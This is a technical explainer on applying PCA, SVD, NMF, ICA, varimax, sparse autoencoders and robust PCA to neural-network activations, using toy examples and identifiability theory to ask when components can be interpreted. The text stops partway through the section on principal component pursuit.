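# PCA, SVD and robust PCA on sparse or non-negative neural activations: when the components can be interpreted

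## Activation matrices, components and the three meanings of "sparse"

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises a large table of numbers by the few directions along which its rows vary most. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained neural networks, apply it to activations, the numbers that each layer of a network produces while processing an input. They hope that each direction will stand for something a person can name, such as dog fur or the past tense. Sometimes it does, but often it blends several properties and can't be named. PCA is based on a matrix factorisation called the singular value decomposition (SVD). Robust PCA is a variant that tolerates a small number of very wrong values.

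The practice predates modern deep learning. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes work from 1991 in which Jeffrey Elman ran PCA on the hidden states of a small recurrent network to track how they changed as the network processed a sentence word by word.

### The activation matrix

Run a network on many inputs, record the d numbers that one layer produces at each input position, and stack the records. The result is the activation matrix X, with n rows and d columns. A row belongs to one position (a token, meaning a word or piece of a word, or else a patch of an image), and a column belongs to one neuron or coordinate of the layer. Real ones are tall. Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023), in *Decomposing Activations into Features*, describe one from the game-playing network AlphaZero: 10,000 board positions of 64 squares each give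 640,000 rows, with 256 columns. A toy version is easier to follow:

| Image patch | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| grass | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| fur and grass | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| empty sky | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The activations in this table come from two features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and we assume here that it corresponds to a direction in activation space. Fur has the direction (2, 1, 0), grass has (0, 1, 2), and the activation vector for the patch with both is their sum. Neuron 2 is polysemantic because it responds to either feature, so its activation alone doesn't show which one is present.

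The toy numbers could come from a ReLU layer. ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative number with zero, so its outputs are never negative and are often exactly zero. It also acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neuron axes a special status. The standard term for such axes, which Barez and colleagues use, is a privileged basis.

The residual stream of a transformer is a running total. Each layer reads the current vector and adds the output of its attention block, which moves information between tokens, and of its multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. This addition gives no coordinate axis a special role, the values take both signs, and hardly any of them are exactly zero. Activations inside an MLP can be non-negative or mixed in sign, depending on the activation function. The original transformer used ReLU, which never outputs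 negative values, but many current models use gated functions whose outputs can be negative.

### PCA and the SVD

PCA starts by subtracting each column's mean, which is called centring. Every column of the toy table has mean 1, so the rows become (1, 0, −1), (−1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1). The first principal component, PC1, is the unit-length direction along which the centred rows have the greatest variance. PC2 is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to PC1, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones.

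The SVD writes any matrix as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and of V are perpendicular unit vectors and Σ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. Apply it to the centred matrix and it delivers PCA whole:

- The columns of V are the components. The entries of a column are its loadings, the weight of each neuron in that component.
- The matrix UΣ holds the scores, which give the strength of each component at each position.
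- The share of variance that component j explains is σⱼ² divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. Whatever the retained components leave over is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).

In the toy table, PC1 has equal loadings of 0.58 on all three neurons, explains 60% of the variance, and has scores of 0, 0, 1.73 and −1.73 on the four patches. PC2 has loadings of 0.71, 0 and −0.71, explains the other 40%, and has scores of 1.41, −1.41, 0 and 0. Together they rebuild the table perfectly. PC1 is fur plus grass and PC2 is fur minus grass. Neither is fur or grass alone, because the two features overlap on neuron 2 and principal components have to be perpendicular.

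PCA and SVD are equivalent on centred data but differ on raw data. In the toy table, the first SVD direction is the same without centring, but it then accounts for 82% of the sum of squares because it also has to capture the mean. Hänni and colleagues describe PCA as treating the mean as a feature present in every row and running the SVD on what remains. The difference matters for ReLU activations because a non-negative column has a mean of zero only if every entry is zero.

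Eckart and Young proved that no other set of k directions gives a smaller squared error than the top k from the SVD. The components are also nested, so computing one more leaves the earlier ones unchanged. Neither property gives any reason to expect directions that a person can name. If any k directions are mixed by an invertible matrix R and the scores are multiplied by the inverse of R, the reconstruction stays the same. For example, the fur and grass directions reconstruct the toy table exactly as well as their sum and difference do. Choosing between such sets of directions requires a further condition.

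### One problem with different constraints

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin et al., 2023) showed that several methods for finding concepts in image networks all minimise the squared error of X ≈ ZD, but place different constraints on Z and D. Each row of D is a direction, and each row of Z gives the scores of one input position. The paper uses the word "loading" for Z, but other papers may use it for D. ICA fits this template only loosely, since it does not minimise reconstruction error.

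| Method | Scores Z | Directions D |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | any sign | perpendicular, unit length |
| k-means | a single 1 in each row, otherwise 0 | cluster centres |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | non-negative | non-negative |
| Semi-NMF | non-negative | any sign |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | uncorrelated, as non-Gaussian as possible | any sign, at most d of them |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | non-negative, few non-zero per row | any sign, often more than d of them |

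*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) gives a similar list. It describes the scores as non-negative in all of the listed formulations, which is wrong for PCA. Centred scores average to zero, so any component that varies has both positive and negative scores, and a person labelling it has to explain both.

k-means assigns each row to one cluster. It has no way to express "fur and grass" as two things present at once. NMF does, and on the toy table it gives the answer one would want: with two components, fur and grass are the only exact non-negative solution, up to scale and order. The table is a lucky case, because it contains one patch with only fur and one with only grass. Barez and colleagues cite a uniqueness guarantee that rests on pure examples of this kind. In general, finding the best NMF is computationally hard, and the components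 are not nested, so a wrong guess at their number can change all of them.

Fel and colleagues compared PCA with two more constrained methods, NMF and k-means, on the penultimate layers of three image classifiers, using ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each. PCA had the lowest relative reconstruction error (0.54 to 0.73, depending on the network), followed closely by NMF (0.57 to 0.75) and then k-means (0.66 to 0.84). None of the PCA scores were zero, whereas 44 to 68% of the NMF scores were. PCA's directions also changed the most when the researchers repeated the extraction on different subsets of images. Because PCA has no sign constraint, a truncated reconstruction can contain negative values, which a ReLU layer cannot output.

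Plain NMF cannot reproduce the negative activations found in the residual stream and many MLPs, because a product of non-negative matrices has no negative entries. Semi-NMF allows negative entries in D but not in Z, so a feature can lower a neuron's activation but cannot have a negative coefficient. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applies semi-NMF to the MLPs of language models and keeps only the largest loadings in each direction, so that each feature involves a small group of neurons.

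ICA centres the data, as PCA does, then whitens it (rescales it so that every direction has variance 1), which removes the differences in variance that PCA uses to rank components. It then rotates the data until the scores look as non-Gaussian as possible (Liu and Han, 2026, *ICA Lens*). Liu and Han reason that a nameable direction should be near zero on most tokens and large on a few, which makes its distribution very non-Gaussian. According to the classical theory, ICA recovers the true features if they are statistically independent and there are no more than d of them. It is far from clear that features in a network meet either condition.

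A sparse autoencoder is a small network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder computes z = ReLU(Wx + b) from an activation vector x, and the decoder rebuilds x as a sum of dictionary directions weighted by the entries of z. Training minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) also describes TopK, a common alternative that drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest entries.

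The dictionary is often larger than d because of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A high-dimensional space can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones, and if only a few features are active at a time, the interference between them stays small. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) use compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from too few measurements, to argue that such features are recoverable in principle. PCA and ICA return at most d directions, so under superposition they cannot give each feature its own. But superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. Polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

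SAE results are ambiguous too, because the same SAE trained from different random seeds can find very different concepts in the same data, as Squires and Ravikumar (2026) note in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*. They treat each method's constraints as assumptions about how the concepts are distributed, which seems the right way to read the table above. A component is therefore believable only to the extent that the constraint that selected it is a plausible assumption about the concepts.

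### Robust PCA, and three things called sparse

Robust PCA doesn't belong in that table. In *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, Candès, Li and colleagues (2009) assume that X = L + S, where L has low rank (all its rows are combinations of a few directions) and almost all entries of S are zero. The non-zero entries of S can be arbitrarily large, and their positions don't need to be known in advance.

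Robust PCA was designed to address the problem that a single bad entry can distort PCA's results by any amount. If neuron 2's activation on the sky patch changes from 0 to 100, PC1 points almost exactly along neuron 2 and explains more than 99% of the variance. The ideal split would put the original table in L and the single 100 in S. For large matrices that meet certain conditions, a convex optimisation problem called principal component pursuit (PCP) finds such a split, and the components are then computed from L.

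So S is sparse. ReLU activations are sparse too, and so are the codes of a sparse autoencoder, and these are three different facts.

"Sparse entries" means that X itself contains few non-zero numbers. In the toy matrix, 5 of the 12 entries are zero. This sparsity depends on the neuron axes, so rotating the data generally destroys it.

"Sparse codes" means that few features from an unobserved dictionary D are active on any one input. Peng and colleagues explain that a single sentence or image contains very few of the many concepts a whole dataset may span. X itself need not contain any zeros. A residual-stream vector built from twenty active features will typically have no zero coordinates.

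Sparse corruption means that a few entries of X, or a few whole rows, differ greatly from the rest. They may be errors, or real activations so extreme that they distort a method that minimizes squared error, as errors would.

Sparse features won't necessarily end up in S, the sparse part that robust PCA extracts. Suppose that in a matrix the size of AlphaZero's, one feature is active in 100 rows and its direction touches all 256 columns. It adds 25,600 non-zero entries, all in those 100 rows. This contribution is a column of scores times a single direction, so it has rank one and is at least as good a candidate for L as for S. Candès and colleagues explicitly exclude this pattern. If the errors fill a few whole data points (columns in their layout, rows in X), S can itself have low rank, and no method can be sure of separating it from L. Their guarantee assumes that the corrupted positions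 are scattered at random.

Robust PCA splits a matrix into a low-rank part and a sparse part, but the split is ambiguous when the matrix is itself both low-rank and sparse. For example, a matrix with a 1 in one corner and zeros elsewhere could belong to either part, and the data can't determine which. The activation matrix of a ReLU layer whose neurons are nearly always off can come close to this case.

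Whole-row outliers do occur in language models, where some token positions have activation vectors with much larger norms than the rest. Liu and Han handle them without a low-rank split by dividing every row by its norm before fitting ICA.

### What counts as interpretable

Peng and colleagues call a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. The same definition works for a component. PCA maximizes variance explained by construction, whatever its components mean, so researchers use other measures to test whether a component is interpretable.

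The most direct way to test whether components are interpretable is to ask people. In the word intrusion test, an annotator sees the words that score highest on a component, plus one that does not belong, and tries to pick out the intruder. Klindt and colleagues collect results for word vectors, an older and simpler kind of representation than transformer activations. In a 2012 study by Murphy and colleagues, precision on a test of this sort rose from 46.33% with 300 SVD components to 92.33% with non-negative sparse codes. Faruqui and colleagues (2015) found a smaller gain when they converted ordinary word vectors into sparse ones, with accuracy rising from 57% to 71% and agreement between annotators from 70% to 77%. In the 2012 study, SVD and the sparse codes predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well, so the SVD components did contain the information, but in a form that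 people could not read.

Automated explanation scores replace the annotators with a language model. The model is given texts on which the component has high values and texts on which it has low values, and proposes a concept that separates them. A model then marks other texts for that concept, and the score is the agreement between those marks and the component's actual values. In a variant, Shafran and colleagues generate five sentences that express the proposed concept and five neutral ones, then take the logarithm of the ratio between the component's average responses to the two sets. These scores are practical to compute for thousands of components, but they are fallible. Rocchi and colleagues cite evidence that even random dictionaries can get similar scores.

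With labelled examples, one can test whether a component matches a known concept by checking how well its score separates examples that have the concept from those that don't. Peng and colleagues describe a collection of 113 such classification tasks, including one that asks whether a name belongs to a basketball player. This test can only find matches to concepts that someone has already labelled.

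While the measures above concern what a component responds to, the remaining one concerns how it affects the model's output. Researchers remove a component from the activations (ablation) or add more of it (steering) and observe how the output changes. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as 1 minus the ratio of the model's performance after ablation to its performance before, and recommend comparing it with the effect of ablating random components of the same size. In their steering test, Shafran and colleagues have the model continue the words "I think that" while they add or subtract a feature at seven strengths, which makes 112 completions per feature. A language model then grades each completion for fluency and for how clearly it expresses the concept. Barez and colleagues include an effect on behaviour in their definition of a feature, so a direction that tracks a concept perfectly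 does not qualify if changing it has no effect on the model's behaviour.

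## Theory: why directions of greatest variance mix sparse features

All the principal components depend only on the covariance matrix C, which contains the variance of every neuron and the covariance of every pair. The variance along a unit vector w is wᵀCw, and PC1 is the w that maximizes it. Two layers with the same C therefore have the same principal components, even if one has sparse, non-negative activations (mostly zeros, with occasional large values) and the other has Gaussian activations. C doesn't capture this difference in the shape of the distributions.

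Suppose the features have perpendicular unit directions d₁, d₂, … and uncorrelated scores with variances v₁, v₂, …. Then C = v₁d₁d₁ᵀ + v₂d₂d₂ᵀ + …, so each feature direction is an eigenvector of C, with the feature's variance as its eigenvalue. If the variances all differ, C is enough to identify the features, and PCA returns them in order of variance. If two variances are equal, every direction in the plane of those two features has the same variance. Any perpendicular pair in that plane then fits the data equally well, and the pair that PCA returns depends on random variation in the sample.

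### Two features, each active a tenth of the time

Suppose two features have perpendicular unit directions, and each is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Each has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the components depend on how often the features appear together. In the table, "sum" and "difference" are the sum and difference of the two directions, scaled to unit length. The table lists variances for PCA and mean squares for the uncentred SVD.

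| How the features co-occur | PCA (centred) | SVD (uncentred) |
|---|---|---|
| independently | tie: 0.09 in every direction | sum 0.11, difference 0.09 |
| never | difference 0.10, sum 0.08 | tie: 0.10 in every direction |
| in half of their appearances | sum 0.13, difference 0.05 | sum 0.15, difference 0.05 |

If the two features are independent, the covariance matrix C is 0.09 times the identity matrix, so the variance is the same in every direction. If they never occur together, their covariance is −0.01, PC1 is their difference and PC2 is their sum. If they often occur together, PC1 is their sum and PC2 is their difference. In both of these last two cases, neither component is a single feature.

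If two features have equal variance, any non-zero covariance, however small, rotates the components 45 degrees away from them. Unequal variances reduce this rotation. The angle θ between PC1 and the stronger feature satisfies tan 2θ = 2c/(v₁ − v₂), where c is the covariance and v₁ and v₂ are the variances. If the second feature is active with probability 0.05 instead of 0.1, and the two still never co-occur, θ is only 6.6 degrees. PC1 is then 0.99 times the common feature minus 0.12 times the rare one, and a person would probably label it correctly. The leading components usually have the most widely separated variances, so they are more likely to match single features than the hundreds of later ones, leaving aside the damage that a few extreme values can do to PC1.

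Skipping centring only swaps the two problem cases, as the right-hand column shows. This fits the advice in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020), which recommends centring when the factors vary independently and not centring for hard clustering, where each row belongs to only one group.

The data contain information that distinguishes the true axes from the sum and difference axes, but PCA ignores it. One way to measure the difference is to sum the absolute values of the two uncentred scores and average over inputs. In the exclusive case, the result is 0.20 along the true axes, because one score equals 1 on a fifth of the inputs and all other scores are zero. Along the sum and difference axes it is 0.28, because both scores have size 0.71 whenever either feature is active. The average sum of squares is 0.20 for both pairs of axes, so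 squared error can't distinguish them. An absolute-value penalty, like the one in the original sparse autoencoder objective, favours the true axes because their average is lower. The same is true in the independent case, where the averages are 0.20 and 0.27.

But when the two features share more than about 59% of their appearances, their sum and difference have a lower penalty than the features themselves, so minimizing the penalty also produces the mixture.

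### Positive and negative ends

A principal component has both positive and negative scores. A non-negative feature such as dog fur is either absent or present to some degree, so nothing about it corresponds to the negative scores.

The harm this does depends on where the negative scores come from. If a component coincides with a feature that is active on a tenth of inputs, its centred score is 0.9 when the feature is active and −0.1 otherwise. The negative scores then only mark inputs where the feature is inactive, and adding the mean back makes them zero. If PC1 is instead the difference between two features that are never active together, its score is 0.71 when one is active, −0.71 when the other is, and 0 for the 80% of inputs with neither. Someone who looks only at the top-scoring inputs will name the component after one feature and miss the other.

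Negative loadings are also a problem in a ReLU layer. Hänni and colleagues point out that no input can activate a supposed feature with negative loadings by itself, because some neurons would have to go below zero. Other features must always be present to offset the negative part. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, chose NMF over PCA for image networks for a similar reason. Principal components partly cancel when added together, which makes each one hard to interpret alone, whereas NMF parts only accumulate. They applied NMF to the deepest convolutional layer of the image classifier VGG-19, using photographs of a gymnast. With one factor, most of her body was grouped together. With two, her midsection was separated from her limbs, and with three, her arms were separated from her legs. The fourth factor picked out the beam. Tests with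 human raters would be needed to show whether people find such parts easier to name than principal components.

Without centring, the SVD of a non-negative matrix X generally has exactly one component whose entries are all positive. The loadings are the eigenvectors of XᵀX, whose entries are non-negative because they are sums of products of activations. If the neurons do not split into groups that are never active together, the Perron–Frobenius theorem for non-negative matrices implies that the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is unique and has only positive entries. Every other eigenvector is perpendicular to this one and must therefore have both positive and negative entries, because otherwise the products of their entries could not sum to zero. The same argument with XXᵀ applies to the scores.

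For the fur and grass table, XᵀX has the rows (8, 6, 4), (6, 6, 6) and (4, 6, 8). Its leading eigenvector has the same loadings as PC1, but the scores on the four patches are now 1.73 for fur, 1.73 for grass, 3.46 for both and 0 for sky. This component measures total activity. The second eigenvector is the same as PC2, fur minus grass. The two features cancel in this component, so a patch with both fur and grass scores 0, the same as a patch of empty sky.

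If the neurons fall into separate groups, each group has its own non-negative leading vector, and the SVD can return several non-negative components. In a real layer this separation is easily broken, because a single input that activates neurons from two groups joins them.

### Overlapping directions, and more features than dimensions

Fur and grass occur independently in the toy table (each of the four combinations appears once) and have equal variance. If their directions were perpendicular, the two eigenvalues would be equal and the components would not be uniquely determined. Because the directions overlap on neuron 2, the eigenvalues differ. When two unit directions d₁ and d₂ have a cosine of g and their scores are uncorrelated with equal variance v, C has the eigenvectors d₁ + d₂ and d₁ − d₂, with eigenvalues v(1 + g) and v(1 − g). For fur and grass g is 0.2, so PC1 explains 60% of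 the variance and PC2 explains 40%. PCA can't return both features exactly when their directions overlap like this, whatever their variances, because its components are always perpendicular.

Under superposition, there are also fewer principal components than features, so not every feature can have its own component. In symmetrical arrangements, even the way the components mix features is arbitrary. For example, C is a multiple of the identity matrix when three equal, independent features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, or when five such features point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Each principal component then explains exactly half of the variance, and any two perpendicular directions in the plane can serve as the components.

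Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks do store features in such arrangements. They made the features themselves, which makes their experiments a useful check. Each input is a list of n feature values, each of which is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to m numbers by multiplying it by a matrix W, expands it again with the transpose of W, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. Training reduces the error between the output and the original list, with each feature's error weighted by its importance. Column i of W is the direction that stores feature i.

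One experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were dense (S = 0), the network represented each of the five most important features in its own dimension and dropped the rest. A version without the ReLU did this at every level of sparsity, in line with the theory that a linear network can do no better than PCA. With the ReLU, the network stored more features as they became sparser. It first placed pairs of features in opposite directions along one line, then used more elaborate shapes as sparsity increased further. Five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon in two dimensions.

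The ReLU matters because it removes small errors. When a single feature is active, any feature whose direction points partly the opposite way gets a negative output, which the ReLU sets to zero, leaving no error. Errors build up mainly when several interfering features are active at once, which happens less often as features become sparser.

A further experiment used six features in three pairs and varied them from very sparse to dense. The members of a pair were always active together, but their values were unrelated. When the features were very sparse, the network arranged all six in a hexagon with partners side by side. As they became denser, each pair collapsed towards its principal component, (a + b)/√2, and the network stopped storing the difference, (a − b)/√2. At the dense end, the solution was equivalent to PCA.

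These results describe how a network stores features, and running PCA on the activations is a separate step. On the pentagon, PCA has no basis for choosing a direction, for the reason given above. On an opposite pair, a component can match the line perfectly and still carry two features, one at each end, so each end needs its own label. Elhage and colleagues also found that networks tended to give correlated features nearly perpendicular directions, even when the layer as a whole was in superposition. PCA might therefore be justified on a narrow set of inputs that involve only one group of correlated features. They say it is very unclear how much of this generalises from toy networks to real ones.

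### Assumptions that single out the features

Since a good fit leaves the choice of directions open, some further assumption has to settle it. The methods differ in what they assume:

| Method | Features it can recover | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | perpendicular, uncorrelated, all with different variances | sign |
| PCA, then varimax on the scores | independent, heavy-tailed, at most d | order and sign |
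| ICA | independent, at most one of them Gaussian, at most d | order, sign and scale |
| NMF | non-negative, with rows and neurons that involve one feature alone (or a weaker condition) | order and scale |
| Dictionary learning | at most k active on any row, any 2k directions linearly independent | order, sign and scale |

In the 1930s the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed rotating the directions from a factor analysis until most entries were zero, and he later recalled "a storm of protest from the statisticians". Anderson and Rubin showed in 1956 that the objection holds if the underlying factors are Gaussian, because all rotations then fit equally well. Rohe and Zeng use a theorem of James Clerk Maxwell's to explain why other distributions are different. Among distributions of independent variables, only the Gaussian is unchanged by every rotation. If independent features have any other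 distribution, the data contain information about their axes, and sparse features are very far from Gaussian.

Varimax, which Henry Kaiser introduced in 1958, uses this trace. It takes the top k PCA components, rescales their scores to equal variance, and rotates them to maximize the sum of the scores' fourth powers. This sum is larger when scores are usually near zero and occasionally large. The corresponding statistic is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the centred scores divided by their squared variance, which is 3 for a Gaussian. In the independent two-feature example, the kurtosis is 8.1 along the true axes and 5.6 along the sum and difference. Varimax therefore picks the true axes, which PCA cannot distinguish from the sum and difference because the variance is the same along all of them.

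Rohe and Zeng prove that, given enough data, varimax after PCA recovers independent features if each has a kurtosis above 3. They also prove that a variable meets this condition if it is zero more than five-sixths of the time. The feature directions need not be perpendicular, because the rotation acts on the rescaled scores.

Varimax needs the heavy tails to recover the features. In the fur and grass table, each feature is present in half of the patches and has a kurtosis of 1. Their sum and difference have a kurtosis of 2, so varimax would leave PCA's mixtures unchanged. A version of ICA that looks for departures from 3 in either direction would recover the features, since 1 is further from 3 than 2 is. Independence seems to matter less, at least in a small example. The two exclusive features are not independent, but varimax still returns components that each consist of one feature plus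 about 6% of the other.

As a test on real data, Rohe and Zeng used a table of 300,000 *New York Times* articles and 102,660 words, with a 1 wherever an article contains a word. The table is sparse and non-negative, like the output of a ReLU layer. They first discarded twelve of the fifty leading components because a few outlying articles dominated those twelve. In scatter plots of pairs of the remaining components, the points formed streaks from the origin, at an angle to the axes. After varimax, the streaks lined up with the axes. Thurstone had recommended the same plots for diagnosing whether a meaningful rotation exists. Streaks suggest that one does, while a round cloud suggests that all rotations are equally good. These plots are quick to make after running PCA on a layer, and they seem worth checking before naming any component.

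NMF relies on the fact that, if all scores are non-negative, every activation vector lies in the cone that the feature directions span. A row with only one active feature lies on an edge of this cone and gives that feature's direction. Separability is the assumption that such a row exists for every feature. The assumption comes from hyperspectral imaging, where it means that for every material in a scene, some pixel contains only that material (*Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*, 2025).

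Pure rows alone don't make the answer unique, since a wider cone may also contain the data. Uniqueness also requires either a neuron for each feature that responds only to that feature, or a rule that selects the smallest cone. The toy table has such neurons (neuron 1 for fur, neuron 3 for grass), which is why NMF solved it exactly. Most data sets do not have both pure rows and single-feature neurons (separability on both sides), according to *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022).

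Whether pure rows exist depends heavily on sparsity. If a layer has 100 independent features and each is active 10% of the time, a given feature appears alone on about 3 rows in a million. In a matrix of 640,000 rows, like AlphaZero's, that is about two rows. With 200 such features there would be essentially none. A weaker requirement, the sufficiently scattered condition, can replace separability. Each feature must be absent from some rows, and the rows must spread widely enough, but no feature has to appear alone. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) gives the exact definition.

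When activations are non-negative, the individual neurons can already be the interpretable directions. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, consider a classifier with exactly as many neurons as task-relevant underlying variables. They prove, under several idealised assumptions, that if activations are non-negative and training favours small ones, each neuron encodes a single variable at the optimum. In their simulations, neurons slowly reached this state when the variables were sparse and non-negative and the output was a ReLU. They stayed mixed when the output was linear or the variables were spread over a sphere. If a layer had such single-variable neurons with similar variances, PCA would make it harder to interpret, because the components would be mixtures of neurons.

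Dictionary learning, which includes sparse autoencoders, allows more than d directions but assumes that at most k features are active on any input. Two different codes with at most k active features must produce different activation vectors, which they do if any 2k feature directions are linearly independent (the spark condition). The pentagon meets this condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2, because four directions in a plane cannot be linearly independent.

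Under the spark condition, a large enough random sample determines both the directions and the codes. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the number of samples needed is at most (k + 1) times the number of possible sets of k features. For 1,000 features with two active at a time, that is 1.5 million samples, and with three active it is 665 million. Fewer may be enough in practice. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the result to noisy data if the combinations of active features are diverse enough.

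The number of dimensions, d, also matters. Klindt and colleagues cite the standard bound from compressed sensing, which requires d to exceed some constant times K log(N/K), where N is the number of features and K is the number active at once. For 100,000 features with 20 active, K log(N/K) is about 170, and large language models have thousands of coordinates per layer. This is encouraging, but the bound assumes that the directions are already known, and learning them is harder than recovering the features once they are known.

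### Sparse loadings and sparse scores

Sparse PCA makes the loadings sparse rather than the scores. Each component has non-zero loadings on only a few neurons, which makes it easy to see which neurons are involved, but its score may still be non-zero on every input. Sparse autoencoders, and varimax applied to the scores, instead aim for components that are active on few inputs, and they allow loadings on any number of neurons.

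Seeking sparse loadings can conflict with seeking sparse scores. Take a layer with four neurons and two independent features, each active a tenth of the time, with directions (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½). Both features involve every neuron. Their sum, scaled to unit length, is (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0), and their difference is (0, 0.71, 0, 0.71). PCA can't choose between the features and these two mixtures, because all four directions have the same variance. Preferring sparse loadings would select the mixtures, while preferring sparse scores would select the features. In a residual stream, the coordinate axes have no special role, so there is little reason to want sparse loadings.

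According to Rohe and Zeng, modern sparse PCA assumes that the principal components are themselves sparse, while varimax assumes only that they become sparse after a suitable rotation. Rohe and Zeng rotate the scores and the loadings separately, so researchers who report a "varimax rotation" of activations need to specify which one they rotated.

### When sparse autoencoders miss known features

The assumption behind sparse autoencoders suits sparse features far better than PCA's does. But recent theory shows that sparse autoencoders can still miss the true features, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no general theorem yet proves that the features they find are unique and complete.

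Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analysed a simplified sparse autoencoder with no bias or sparsity penalty, whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder. For features in the geometric arrangements that Elhage and colleagues found, an optimal encoder multiplies the activation vector by each true feature direction and applies a ReLU. The encoder's directions are correct, but it can give the wrong scores. Suppose three features have the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, with the first on its own dimension and the other two pointing in opposite directions along a second. The layer stores 0.5 and 0.2. The autoencoder reconstructs these perfectly but gives the features scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature appears weaker than the first, and the third appears absent.

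The layer preserves only the difference between 1.0 and 0.8, so this result doesn't reflect a flaw in the autoencoder. Their other example, however, shows a weakness of the encoder. Three features 120 degrees apart have the values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Equal amounts of all three cancel, so the sparsest non-negative code that fits the activation is 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The autoencoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

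Both kinds of error disappear as features become so sparse that only one is active at a time. Cui and colleagues prove that the true features are the unique optimum in this limit. They also trained autoencoders on 200 synthetic features in 20 dimensions, and each learned direction responded to fewer true features as sparsity rose.

Zhou and Klindt found the same dependence on sparsity in their simulations. With one active variable per input, the variables that dictionary learning recovered had an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true ones, and this fell notably as more variables became active. A sparse decoder trained with supervision recovered the variables almost perfectly from the same activations, so the activations did contain the necessary information. An ordinary linear decoder explained only a share of the variance roughly equal to the number of dimensions divided by the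 number of variables. The same limit applies to a linear decoder that uses principal component scores, because those scores are linear functions of the activations.

Part of the problem is that the encoder is too simple. Klindt and colleagues report a proof that it can't achieve the best possible recovery, and more expressive encoders did better in the work they cite.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask whether two training runs agree, as they must if both have found the true features. They prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders with the same dictionary can reconstruct the data equally well and still activate different features. They also prove that two runs nearly agree on directions and codes if the reconstruction error is low, the directions that occur together are close to perpendicular, and features appear in varied combinations.

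Their synthetic data came from 4,096 known directions in 768 dimensions. Two runs of a standard TopK autoencoder agreed poorly. After matching, the two runs' directions had an average cosine of only 0.61, and 11% of the features active in either run were active in both. This was partly because the synthetic features could take negative values, while a TopK autoencoder normally returns only positive scores. When the researchers allowed negative scores, the average cosine rose to 0.94 and the overlap in active features to 49%. When they also encouraged near-perpendicular directions and used a five-step encoder, the two runs agreed almost perfectly.

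On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the full set of changes improved reconstruction but not agreement. The cosine was 0.80, against 0.81 for the standard autoencoder, and the overlap was 38%, against 40%. Making only one of the changes, allowing negative scores, raised the cosine to 0.87 and the overlap to 63%, both above the standard autoencoder. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining obstacle for the five-step encoder is that it is hard to train.

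## Theory: what robust PCA separates, when it succeeds and what it costs

Robust PCA limits the effect of a few extreme values on the principal components. But it does not choose better axes, and it adds an assumption about how widely a feature spreads over tokens and neurons.

### Principal component pursuit

The obvious way to split X into L + S is to minimise the rank of L plus some constant times the number of non-zero entries in S. This problem is NP-hard, as Chandrasekaran, Sanghavi and colleagues (2009), in *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition*, point out, so nobody expects a fast algorithm that always solves it. They and Candès and colleagues proposed the same replacement within months of each other. It swaps both counts for sums. The nuclear norm ‖L‖* is the sum of the singular values of L, and ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of S. PCP then solves:

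minimise ‖L‖* + λ‖S‖₁ subject to L + S = X

Both sums are convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. A penalty on the sum of singular values pushes many of them to exactly zero, which lowers the rank. The original sparse autoencoder penalty likewise pushes many scores to exactly zero.

The constant λ sets the penalty on entries in S relative to the penalty on singular values of L. Candès and colleagues recommend λ = 1/√max(n, d). Activation matrices usually have more tokens than coordinates, so this is normally 1/√n, or 0.001 for a million tokens.

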